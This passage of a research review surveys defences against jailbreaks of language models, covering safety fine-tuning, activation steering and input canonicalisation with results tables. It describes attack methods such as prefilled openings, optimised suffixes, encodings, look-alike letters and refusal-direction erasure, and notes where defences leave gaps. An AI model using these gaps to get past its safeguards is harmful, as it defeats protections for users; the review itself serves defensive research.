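The most direct remedy is to train on recovery examples, which start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that this made models more robust to several common attacks. Preference pairs can teach the same skill, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a dataset for training models to backtrack from unsafe text.

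Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, built recovery into the loss of a method called DOOR. For each pair it minimises:

−log π(y⁺ | x, first k tokens of y⁻) − (2/β) log σ(−β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

The first term trains the model to refuse even after a random number of tokens of a harmful answer. The second lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Because the terms are separate, the training signal towards refusal does not weaken when the harmful answer becomes unlikely, as it does in DPO. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for turning to a refusal, such as "cannot". *TLRS-DPO* (2026) also works token by token, but reduces the weight of high-risk tokens in the rejected answer.

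Other methods train the activations directly. Circuit breakers push the model's activations on harmful conversations away from their original values and keep those on harmless conversations the same, but do not specify where the harmful activations should go. Zhang and colleagues' method, DeepAlign, sets a direction. It takes the difference between the original model's activations in a safe conversation and in a harmful one, and trains the model to shift its activations along that difference when it is partway through a harmful answer. The difference resembles a steering vector, except that training builds the shift into the weights.

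Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's activations that would make it comply, and trains the model to refuse despite them. Coalson and Hong's method is similar, but it removes refusal directions during training instead of searching for the most damaging change.

### Controlled comparisons

Zhao and colleagues tested several of these methods on Llama-3-8B. The first four columns of the table show ASR and the last shows the refusal rate on XSTest, all as percentages.

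| Training | Prefilled opening | Optimised suffix (GCG) | Optimised fluent prompt (AutoDAN) | Multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| SFT with recovery examples | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 44.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 40.4 |

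DPO more than halved the ASR of the suffix attack but had no effect on multi-turn attacks. Training the model to recover from a harmful opening helped most against prefilled openings. Circuit breakers did best against the other three attacks and worst of the trained models against prefilling. But Zhao and colleagues used a ready-made circuit-breaker model, so its training data may account for part of the difference.

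Kumar and colleagues ran a cleaner test of DPO. They took versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the refusal behaviour, and trained each with the same data and settings. Depending on the model, standard DPO cut the ASR of prefilled openings from 82–89% to 34–60%, and the ASR of suffixes optimised on the original models from about 68% to 16–32%. DPO therefore gives substantial protection, but far from enough to rely on alone.

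The researchers then changed the order of training without changing the loss. Their method, Staged-Competence, starts with pairs where the untrained model's answer is close to the safe one, and gradually adds harder pairs. It also splits training into three stages and replaces the reference model with the latest tuned model after each stage. This resets the margin to zero, so σ(−m) returns to 0.5 and the model can again learn as strongly as it did at the start of training.

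Averaged over the three models and five attacks, the ASR fell from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9%. Three of the attacks optimised new prompts against each trained model, though on only 40 requests each. The over-refusal rate on XSTest stayed between 0% and 1.6% under both methods, and general knowledge scores fell by at most three points. The training also had a larger effect later in a harmful answer, lowering the log-probability of each token between the 20th and 100th by 9.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

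Kumar and colleagues also checked their judge against human labels on 200 answers. Its labels matched on 93%, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers labelled safe, so the true ASRs are probably somewhat higher. The gains may be smaller in practice, because most developers start from models that already refuse. The original safety-trained versions of the three models gave few harmful answers to begin with, so the method had little to remove.

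DeepAlign's results are even stronger, though they come from its own designers. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an attack that hides the request in a code-completion task had an ASR of 89.8% with no defence, 45.2% with circuit breakers and 0% with DeepAlign. FLRT, which optimises long prompts using a deliberately corrupted copy of the model, had ASRs of 94.6%, 81.0% and 6.0% respectively. When the designers redirected FLRT at the model layers they had trained, it succeeded on at most 7 of 100 requests.

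### Choosing the pairs

The labels in public preference data are often wrong for safety training. Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in one widely used dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, were unsafe, because annotators had only marked the safer of two answers. In another, HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, including a refusal to give out a senator's home address. Only 11.8% of the pairs across the two datasets had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO described in *BSO* (2026), repairs some pairs instead of discarding them. It swaps the answers if only the rejected one is safe, and requires a larger margin when exactly one of the two is unsafe.

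Developers must also decide what counts as a good answer to a harmful request. Terse refusals are easy to collect but teach the model a narrow habit that an attacker can target. Zhang and colleagues instead rewrote each harmful request into a harmless one with similar wording, and used the model's answer to the rewrite as the preferred response to the original. For example, the preferred response to a request for ways to break into a network might explain how to protect one.

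One experiment compared refusals with relevant safe answers by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The code-completion attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.7% after training on refusals and 63.8% after training on relevant safe answers. For SCAV, an attack that alters the model's activations directly, the rates were 15.4% and 7.7%. Replacing the safe conversations in DeepAlign with refusals raised SCAV's ASR from 7.9% to 63.1%. These results suggest that varied safe answers make a model less dependent on a single refusal direction, although neither experiment used DPO. Varied safe answers also make results harder to measure, because pattern matching would count a safe partial answer as a successful attack.

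The choice of pairs also affects how the model responds to harmless requests. If every prompt in the training set is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing anything that resembles those prompts. Zhao and colleagues mixed in ordinary harmless instructions, but DPO still raised the XSTest refusal rate on Llama-3-8B by 4.7 percentage points. Ordinary instructions rarely look dangerous, so the model learns little from them about the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Recovery examples carry a similar risk, because the model may learn to refuse after innocuous openings if the harmful answer's first few words are innocuous.

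Preference pairs can target over-refusal directly by using harmless requests that sound dangerous, with a helpful answer marked as preferred and a refusal as rejected. The closest test of this approach is DeepAlign, which trains the model to keep its normal activations on the harmless rewrites. Its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench was 10.1%, compared with 11.9% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 53.7% for circuit breakers. However, circuit breakers left the refusal rate almost unchanged in Zhao and colleagues' test on XSTest, so how much over-refusal they appear to cause depends heavily on the test set.

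## Activation steering: how it works and what it achieves alone

A steering vector records how a model's activations differ between two kinds of prompt. To make one, a researcher runs the model on a set of prompts of each kind and saves the residual stream at one model layer and one token position. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean of h over set A) − (mean of h over set B)

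The operator then adds it to the residual stream h, scaled by the steering strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α moves the activation towards set A, and a negative α moves it away. The operator can change α for each request.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues applied this recipe to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Set A held 128 harmful instructions and set B held 128 harmless ones. The researchers saved activations at every layer for each template token after the user's text, where the model has read the whole request and is about to answer. Each combination of layer and token position gave one candidate vector. They kept the candidate that best induced refusal when added and prevented it when erased, with the least change to other behaviour.

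To erase a direction, they subtracted each activation's component along it:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Here r̂ is the vector scaled to length one. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction at every layer greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

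The best model layer is usually near the middle. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, repeated the search on newer models and chose model layer 15 for Gemma 2 2B, 12 for Llama 3.2 3B and 20 for Qwen 3 8B. The best token position also varied, from the last token of the prompt to the eighth from the end.

The steering strength is harder to choose. Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds 2. Plain harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones average (0, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives v = (4, −1).

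| Request | No steering | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | (0, 2), answers | (1.6, 1.6), answers | (3.2, 1.2), refuses |
| Harmless but risky-sounding | (0.6, 2), answers | (2.2, 1.6), refuses | (3.8, 1.2), refuses |
| Role-play jailbreak | (1, 1), answers | (2.6, 0.6), refuses | (4.2, 0.2), refuses |
| Cipher jailbreak | (−1, 1), answers | (0.6, 0.6), answers | (2.2, 0.2), refuses |

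No single steering strength α works here, because the cipher jailbreak starts further from refusal than the ordinary harmless request. Any α that stops the jailbreak also blocks the harmless request. Steering also lowers the second coordinate, which the model may use for something unrelated to refusal.

### One direction or several

Later evidence suggests that one direction does not capture all refusal. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) examined requests in rewritten scripts, such as leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. In small models, erasing the direction computed from plain English removed at most 2% of refusals of leetspeak requests. A change of language mattered much less. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, erasing the direction computed from Arabic removed 51% of refusals of English requests.

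The gap appeared in models that read the rewritten script well. In three Gemma models that read Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters and digits) poorly, the ordinary Arabic direction still controlled refusal. These experiments removed refusal, so they did not test whether adding the English vector would make a model refuse a leetspeak request. If it would not, canonicalising the text first might help the steering work.

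Vectors that point in different directions can still act through the same parts of a model. Cheng and colleagues made three refusal vectors for each of two models, Gemma and Llama, one by subtracting means and two by training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the steered answers. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, and the connections that mattered for one vector also worked for the others.

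They also found that steering mostly changes what information attention passes on. Attention computes scores, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and values, which hold the information it draws. Freezing all the scores at their unsteered levels weakened steering by 8.83% on average, but freezing the values weakened it by 64%. Blocking the vector's direct effect on the perceptrons weakened it by about 45%.

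The researchers could set 85% to 96% of each vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. They studied only refusal, at one layer per model, and on plain requests instead of jailbreaks. Still, the results give a concrete reason to expect steering to interact with preference tuning, which can change the weights that process these values.

### A vector from one jailbreak used against another

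The two sets of prompts can also be jailbreaks and the same harmful requests in plain wording. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, subtracted jailbreak vectors computed from such sets at a middle layer while the model processed other jailbreaks. They tested only prompts that had already succeeded, so the ASR without steering was 100%.

On Vicuna 13B, vectors from 13 types of jailbreak cut the average attack success rate (ASR) to between 0% and 13%. On Qwen1.5 14B, every vector cut it to 1% or less. A vector made from gibberish suffixes stopped every tested jailbreak on both models, including role-play and other readable prompts. Random vectors of the same length also stopped some jailbreaks, leaving ASRs of 57% to 71% on the four weaker models. Some of the protection therefore comes simply from disturbing the model, but the jailbreak vectors were far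 more effective than random ones.

One feature the jailbreaks share is that they suppress the model's internal signal of harm. Removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors raised the average attack success rate on Vicuna 13B from 2% to 48%. On MPT 7B, it rose only from 5% to 7%, so the vectors must contain something else that matters.

At the only strength tested, the defence lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 on Llama models and 16 on Qwen, where the defence had worked best. The tests left out Base64 and multi-turn attacks, so the common mechanism may not extend to them.

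### Why a fixed strength costs usefulness

Adding the same vector on every request makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, found that such steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts on all seven models they tested. With weaker steering, the model refuses fewer harmless requests but also blocks fewer attacks.

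Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroArmor*, measured a moderate version of this trade-off on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 2,416 jailbreak prompts and 2,925 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench. Fixed steering cut the attack success rate from 41.6% to 23.9% and raised the over-refusal rate from 30.3% to 33.5%.

Nearly all of that improvement came from two kinds of attack. Steering cut successful Base64 prompts from 300 to 1 and successful Zulu prompts from 281 to 162. Across the seven other attack families combined, successes fell only from 423 to 415. The drop overstates the gain in safety, because this ASR counts any answer that is not blocked. A GPT-4 judge rated 620 answers harmful without steering and 443 with it. If this pattern holds elsewhere, fixed steering would partly duplicate a canonicaliser that decodes Base64, and would add little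 against role-play.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the remedies into two groups. Vector calibration tries to remove the parts of the vector that cause false refusals, but still applies the result to every prompt. Conditional steering, a form of gated steering, leaves the vector unchanged and applies it only to prompts that look harmful.

### CAST: a switch

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), the method that Lee and colleagues proposed, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v pushes towards refusal, and the condition vector c detects harmful prompts. The rule is:

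h′ = h + f(s)αv, where s = cos(h, projection of h onto c)

The function f is a switch that equals 1 on one side of a threshold θ and 0 on the other. The similarity s is high when the activation lies close to the line through c. Which side of θ counts as harmful depends on the model layer. In one model, CAST checked layer 7 and steered whenever s fell below 0.048.

Lee and colleagues made the condition vector by generating 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, pairing each with a harmless instruction and taking the direction along which the activations varied most. For the behaviour vector, they attached 100 typical refusals and 100 typical agreeable openings to harmless instructions. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of the side effects of such interventions, uses the same refusal vector for plain steering and CAST, so the two differ only in CAST's gate.

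A search over model layers, thresholds and comparison directions finds the setting that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplemented CAST, limits this search to the first 15 layers, or the first half of the layers in shallower models. The check runs only while the model reads the prompt, so an answer that later becomes harmful cannot trigger it.

CAST worked well on plain harmful requests. It raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, a lightly safety-trained model, from 19.3% to 83.3% on these requests, and from 1.0% to 2.4% on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Qwen 1.5 1.8B's refusal rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful requests and from 0% to 2.2% on the ordinary instructions. But the harmful requests were not jailbreaks, and ordinary instructions are an easy test of over-refusal.

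CAST did much worse in *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which tested it against seven jailbreaks. It cut the average attack success rate from 61.9% to 36.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 58.6% to 58.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.7% to 65.9% on Gemma-2-9B. The paper attributes this to CAST's gate, which separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones and so works poorly on jailbreaks, which imitate harmless requests.

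### AdaSteer: a strength set by position

AdaSteer replaces the switch with a strength that varies from prompt to prompt. It uses two directions, both measured from μ, the average activation on harmful requests that the model answered. The rejection direction d₁ runs from μ to the average for harmful requests that the model refused. The harmfulness direction d₂ runs from μ to the average for harmless requests that it answered, so despite its name it points towards harmless prompts. The position of a new prompt along each direction sets a strength:

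p₁ = (h − μ)·d₁ and p₂ = (h − μ)·d₂

λ₁ = w₁p₁ + b₁ and λ₂ = w₂p₂ + b₂

h′ = h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

The first term pushes the model towards refusal, and more strongly for prompts that lie further from refusal. The second pushes it towards answering, and more strongly for prompts that look harmless. To fit w and b, the researchers measured how much steering was needed to change the model's response to prompts at different positions. They then adjusted both values using a small set of jailbreaks kept separate from the test.

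Real activations showed the same problem as the two-dimensional example. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three harmless test sets averaged between −41 and −51 along the rejection direction. One jailbreak averaged −26 and the other six between −64 and −75, so no single cut-off on this direction separates attacks from harmless prompts. Along the harmfulness direction, the harmless sets averaged between 6 and 18, while the jailbreaks averaged between −13 and −26.

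AdaSteer cut the average ASR over the seven attacks to 8.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, 8.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and 14.1% on Gemma-2-9B. The over-refusal rate, averaged over XSTest and a similar set, OKTest, fell from about 6% to 2% on Llama and from 14% to 7% on Gemma, but rose from 5% to 9% on Qwen. Without the compliance term, AdaSteer defended Llama about as well, but the over-refusal rate was about 26%.

The compliance vector, v₂ = d₁(d₁ᵀd₂), is a multiple of the rejection direction d₁, so at each model layer both terms push along that direction. The harmfulness direction d₂ affects only the size and sign of the push. An ablation is consistent with this reading: replacing v₂ with a reversed copy of the rejection vector changed the defence on Llama by less than one percentage point and raised over-refusal by less than three.

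### AlphaSteer: a projection

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It computes the steering vector from the activation itself, with two matrices M and P:

h′ = h + αMPh

P removes the part of an activation that lies in directions harmless prompts use, and M turns the rest into a refusal vector r. To build P, Sheng and colleagues stack the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H. They compute HHᵀ and keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero. These eigenvectors span the null space, the set of directions in which the harmless activations have no component. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U, P = UUᵀ and PH = 0. They then fit M by regularised least squares so that MPh is close to r when h is the activation of a harmful prompt.

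For a harmless prompt like those in the sample, Ph is close to zero, so even a large α barely changes the activation. This cannot work in the earlier two-dimensional example, because the two harmless requests, at (0, 2) and (0.6, 2), span the plane and leave no null space. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but the guarantee still covers only harmless prompts that resemble the sample. Like gates, AlphaSteer also fails to steer any jailbreak whose activation lies in the directions that harmless prompts use.

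Sheng and colleagues found that AlphaSteer induced refusal more reliably than earlier steering methods across many jailbreaks, and largely preserved the model's general abilities. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), however, a method that adjusts steering strength token by token gave a better trade-off with MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer on all three models tested, with the largest gap on Qwen 2.5 7B. Each comparison comes from the designers of the winning method, so an independent test would be more convincing than either.

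### NeuroArmor: comparison with safe versions of the prompt

NeuroArmor compares each prompt with safe prompts on the same topic. It writes three safe variants of the prompt, such as a request to analyse the risks or a request for a lawful alternative, and runs the model on all four. It then measures how far the original's activation differs from those of the variants along a safety direction, and how widely the four activations spread. A small classifier trained on reference examples flags unusual values, supplemented by fixed rules about wording and multi-turn conversations.

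If a flagged prompt looks malicious, the system moves the activation towards refusal. If it looks like a harmless request with suspicious wording, the system moves the activation towards a helpful and harmless reading. Unflagged prompts pass through unchanged.

On the test set where fixed steering left an ASR of 23.9%, NeuroArmor left 1.6%. Its average over-refusal rate on the XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard prompts was 22.1%, below the undefended model's 30.3%, but the rate differed widely between the two sets. On Llama, NeuroArmor still refused 47.8% of OR-Bench-Hard, down from 65.4%, and 4.0% of the 250 standard safe prompts in XSTest, up from 3.2%. On Gemma-2-9B, the ASR fell from 53.5% to 1.9%. Multi-turn attacks were the hardest to stop, with an ASR of 13.8% on Llama and 26.2% on Gemma.

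The gate accounts for most of the benefit to harmless users. When Lin and colleagues applied the intervention to every prompt, the attack success rate was zero, but the model refused every harmless request. Without the safe variants, the detector let through 30.3% of attacks. These figures describe a whole system, of which steering is only one part. If the system has no stored variants for a prompt, it chooses templates by looking for words such as "malware" or "base64", which an attacker could avoid. Processing several variants of each prompt also adds computation.

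### TERM: no vector at all

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, drop the steering vector and rescale the update that one model layer makes to the residual stream:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + ω(aₗ + mₗ)

With ω = 1 the layer works normally, with ω = 0 it contributes nothing, and with ω = −1 its update is reversed. TERM sets ω from attention entropy, a measure of how evenly attention spreads over earlier tokens. At each step of the answer, it compares the current entropy with the entropy at the end of the prompt, subtracts a small margin and converts the difference into a number η between 0 and 1. A running average C smooths these numbers over time:

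Cₜ = ρCₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)ηₜ

ωₜ = max(−1, 1 − βCₜ)

The constant ρ controls how long past steps continue to count, and β controls how strongly the method reacts. The value of ω falls further the longer attention stays more diffuse than it was at the end of the prompt.

The table compares TERM with earlier methods, using ASRs converted from the researchers' defence rates. Each cell gives the average ASR over the seven attacks from the AdaSteer tests, then the average over-refusal rate on XSTest and OKTest, both in per cent. Jailbreak Antidote steers with a fixed strength, and Surgical applies a calibrated vector to every prompt.

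| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 / 5.6 | 58.6 / 5.0 | 69.7 / 13.7 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.4 / 8.6 | 30.4 / 6.8 | 58.4 / 16.7 |
| Surgical | 24.3 / 17.6 | 60.0 / 4.8 | 21.0 / 9.4 |
| CAST | 36.6 / 5.0 | 58.0 / 4.4 | 65.9 / 18.1 |
| AdaSteer | 8.1 / 2.1 | 8.3 / 8.9 | 14.1 / 7.2 |
| TERM | 3.0 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 0.6 | 10.7 / 6.8 |

The two methods that vary steering strength continuously did best on all three models. TERM's ranking above AdaSteer is less certain. The attack results for the older methods are almost all identical to those in the AdaSteer paper, so the comparison is fair only if both teams used the same prompts and judged the answers in the same way.

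It is also unclear why TERM works. When Dang and colleagues stopped ω from going below zero, which prevented it from reversing a layer's update, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 58.3%, close to that of the undefended model. Nearly all the protection therefore depends on these reversals, but nothing in the rule directs them towards refusal. In measurements on Llama, activations nevertheless moved towards the refusal direction on suffix attacks and away from it on XSTest.

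The gains were uneven on other models. On Qwen3-1.7B, the attack success rate fell from 55.4% to 13.0%, but on Qwen3-8B it fell only from 33.3% to 31.6%. On Gemma3-4B it fell from 57.3% to 36.7%, while the over-refusal rate on XSTest and OKTest rose from 8.7% to 11.7%. Dang and colleagues left adaptive and multi-turn attacks to later work.

### Sparse features and the price of strength

Another way to limit side effects is to use a steering vector that affects fewer unrelated concepts. In ordinary activations, many concepts share the same dimensions, so steering one disturbs others. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each of these features corresponds more closely to a single concept.

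In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) built a defence called CC-Delta on this idea. They took harmful requests that appear word for word inside a jailbreak and compared the features of those words with and without the jailbreak around them. They used a statistical test to pick out features that shifted consistently. CC-Delta moves the top n of these back by their average shift multiplied by α, then converts the result into an ordinary activation.

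For fixed n and α, CC-Delta steers at a fixed strength by adding one precomputed vector to the residual stream. Its advantage comes from how the researchers made that vector. When they removed both the word-by-word comparison and the statistical test, the method improved safety only with a severe loss of usefulness.

The CC-Delta experiments covered four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and 13 attacks, only five of which were used to learn the features. For the same loss of usefulness, CC-Delta made all four models safer than ordinary mean-difference steering did, and the gap was wider on attacks that were not used to learn the features. Latent adversarial training, which changes the weights, reached higher peak safety on three of the models, but an operator cannot adjust its strength after training.

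The researchers also varied n and α to see how extra safety affected usefulness. Effective protection usually required steering tens to hundreds of features, and raising either n or α generally made the model safer but less useful. Scores on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell roughly in a straight line as safety rose, while MMLU accuracy stayed almost unchanged for large gains in safety. By contrast, earlier work by O'Brien and colleagues, who steered features active when a model refuses, found substantial MMLU losses as strength increased.

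The IFEval score probably fell because many jailbreaks consist of elaborate instructions, so a vector that makes the model less likely to follow them also makes it less likely to follow legitimate ones. A knowledge test alone would miss most of this damage. The usefulness score combined IFEval, MMLU and the fluency of the answers, none of which measures how often the steered model refuses harmless requests.

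## Input canonicalisation: how it works and what it achieves alone

Unicode, the standard for storing text on computers, gives every character its own number. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts but have different numbers, and a tokeniser works from the numbers. A common word such as "sugar" usually has a single token. If a user replaces its "a" with the Cyrillic one, the tokeniser has to build the word from smaller pieces, and the model receives different vectors. The model may still recognise the word, but it learned to refuse mostly from examples in ordinary spelling.

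Estimates of how well such disguises work vary widely. In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, Sarabamoun (2025) tested seven open models and recorded average success rates of 64.3% for Base64, 67.1% for hexadecimal, 54.2% for invisible characters and 42.1% to 58.7% for look-alike letters. GPT-OSS-20B resisted far better than the other six, with an average attack success rate of 18.5% across all the attacks. Coalson and Hong measured an average success rate of 1.3% on five other open models, using Base64, ROT13 (a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places) and text without vowels.

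How answers were judged probably explains much of the gap. Sarabamoun used ten base prompts and judged answers largely by keywords, a method that tends to inflate success rates. Small models often cannot read Base64. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that none of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could read it. One of the four was a version of Mistral 7B, for which Sarabamoun recorded 90% success with encodings.

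### What each step repairs

A canonicaliser applies fixed rules, and each rule undoes one kind of disguise.

| Disguised form of "sugar" | What restores it |
|---|---|
| ｓｕｇａｒ (full-width letters) | NFKC normalisation |
| 𝐬𝐮𝐠𝐚𝐫 (mathematical bold) | NFKC normalisation |
| sugаr (with a Cyrillic "а") | Look-alike table |
| "sugar" with an invisible character after the "s" | Removal of invisible characters |
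| c3VnYXI= (Base64) | Decoding |
| 5ug4r (leetspeak) | A rule that turns digits back into letters |
| "the white crystals people stir into tea" | None of these |

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms for text, including NFKC. NFKC breaks each character into its simplest parts, replacing variants such as full-width letters, ligatures and superscripts with plain characters. It then puts any accents in a fixed order and recombines letters and accents where it can. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "о" because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. It also keeps zero-width spaces, which are invisible, and never changes text made up only of ASCII (the basic English letters, digits and punctuation), so Base64 and leetspeak pass through unchanged.

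NFKC can also change the meaning of harmless text. For example, it turns 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

Look-alike letters need a separate table. The best known is in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also called Technical Standard 39, which gives a procedure for checking whether two strings look the same. A program decomposes each string, drops invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with the one the table lists for its shape, and decomposes the string again. If the two results match, a reader could confuse the original strings.

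The Consortium designed this procedure for comparison and says that its output is not for display. For example, the table turns the digit "1" into the letter "l", which would spoil requests containing numbers. The table also conflicts with NFKC in places. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, gives the example of the old long s, "ſ", which NFKC turns into "s" and the table turns into "f". The string "teſt" therefore becomes "test" if NFKC runs first, but "teft" if the table is applied first.

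*TRYLOCK* (Thornton, 2026) describes a canonicaliser that applies NFKC and then a table of 847 character pairs. The published rules do not remove invisible characters, so a zero-width space inside a word would apparently survive.

Removing these characters is simple and can restore the original exactly. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this on documents used to evaluate detectors of AI-written text. Deleting the inserted characters and applying NFKC restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had changed characters that were already in the original.

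Encodings need rules that find the encoded text and decode it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner for AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught look-alike letters, zero-width characters and full-width letters, but missed Base64 and URL encoding because it had no decoding step. An attacker can also nest encodings, so the paper recommends decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning it at every stage.

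### Ordinary text that the rules damage

Thornton's table maps the Cyrillic letters that resemble a, c, e, o, p, x and y to their Latin counterparts. Every letter in "сахар" (sugar) is on that list, so the canonicaliser turns the word into the Latin string "caxap". Most Russian words are only partly affected. In "молоко" (milk), it replaces each "о" and leaves the other letters Cyrillic. The canonicaliser thus creates the mixture of scripts that it is supposed to remove, and a model might miss a harmful Russian request or refuse a harmless one. Thornton trained the system only on English attacks, so the results do not show how serious this problem is.

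A narrower rule would leave most Russian text unchanged. One sanitiser in *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a study of injected instructions, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes only inside Latin words. It would leave "сахар" alone but miss "ѕсоре", an all-Cyrillic string that looks like the English word "scope". The Unicode Consortium notes that a check for such strings is likely to flag many legitimate ones in both scripts. A canonicaliser therefore needs to use the language of the surrounding text as well as the letters in each word.

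Removing invisible characters can also change what a word means. The Persian word for "a letter" becomes "names of" when the invisible non-joiner before its last two letters is removed. Some Malayalam and Sinhala words also need such characters to be written correctly. For identifiers such as usernames, the Consortium recommends allowing them only where they affect how neighbouring letters join, and a canonicaliser could use the same test.

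Accents cause a similar problem. The clean-up procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), built for detecting AI-written text, strips accents from letters. This does little harm in English, but in Vietnamese it would turn "má" (mother) into "ma" (ghost). Adding missing accents is just as risky, because one unaccented spelling can stand for several words.

*Baszta* (2026) is a safety classifier for Polish. Its canonicaliser replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, repairs spacing, collapses repeated letters and reverses leetspeak, while protecting web addresses, emails and numbers. It does not restore missing accents. On 520 prompts under six kinds of disguise, it cut the share of changed verdicts from 8.7% to 3.0% and removed the effect of look-alike letters. Polish uses the Latin alphabet, so replacing Cyrillic letters does its users little harm, but the result does not carry over to Russian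 or Greek.

Decoding rules can misfire on text in any language. Thornton's Base64 pattern matches any run of at least 20 letters, digits, plus signs or slashes, and the hexadecimal pattern matches any run of at least eight digits or letters from a to f. A typical file hash, a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal characters, matches both and decodes without error into meaningless bytes. The 20-letter word "internationalisation" matches the Base64 pattern and also decodes into meaningless bytes. The phone number 5551234567 matches the hexadecimal pattern and decodes to "UQ#Eg".

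Raising the minimum length would reduce these errors but let more short encoded messages through. The Base64 rule already misses "c3VnYXI=". Keeping the decoded text only if it is readable would be a better safeguard. Thornton uses such a check for ROT13, comparing pairs of letters with those in English, but the Base64 rule only checks that decoding succeeds.

### Who receives the decoded text

A canonicaliser can send its output to the model, to a classifier that judges the request, or to both. TRYLOCK appends decoded text to the prompt that its classifier reads, and the classifier sets the steering strength. If only the classifier receives this text, a wrongly decoded phone number may distort the risk estimate, but it cannot corrupt the question the model answers. But the model then still reads the disguised request, which its refusal training and steering vector may not cover.

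Classifiers could benefit a lot from decoding. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each blocked at most 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any cipher tested. The guardrail described in *DecipherGuard* (2025), which decodes prompts before classifying them, stopped 94.05% of jailbreak prompts across ten attacks, while existing guardrails stopped between 28.67% and 57.65%. These figures compare whole guardrails, so decoding may account for only part of the difference.

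Giving the model the cleaned text lets it apply what it learned from plain requests, but also makes the request easier to understand for a model that would have struggled with the disguise. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with an attack that repeatedly tries new variants of a request, each with scrambled letters, random capitals and added noise. The canonicaliser applied NFKC, converted everything to lower case and collapsed extra spaces. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the attack's success rate on a single try from 11.3% to 15.0%. With 100 tries, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests with or without the canonicaliser.

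The canonicaliser undid the random capitals but not the scrambling. All 100 variants of each request remained different, so the attacker had as many chances as before, and the model received slightly clearer text each time.

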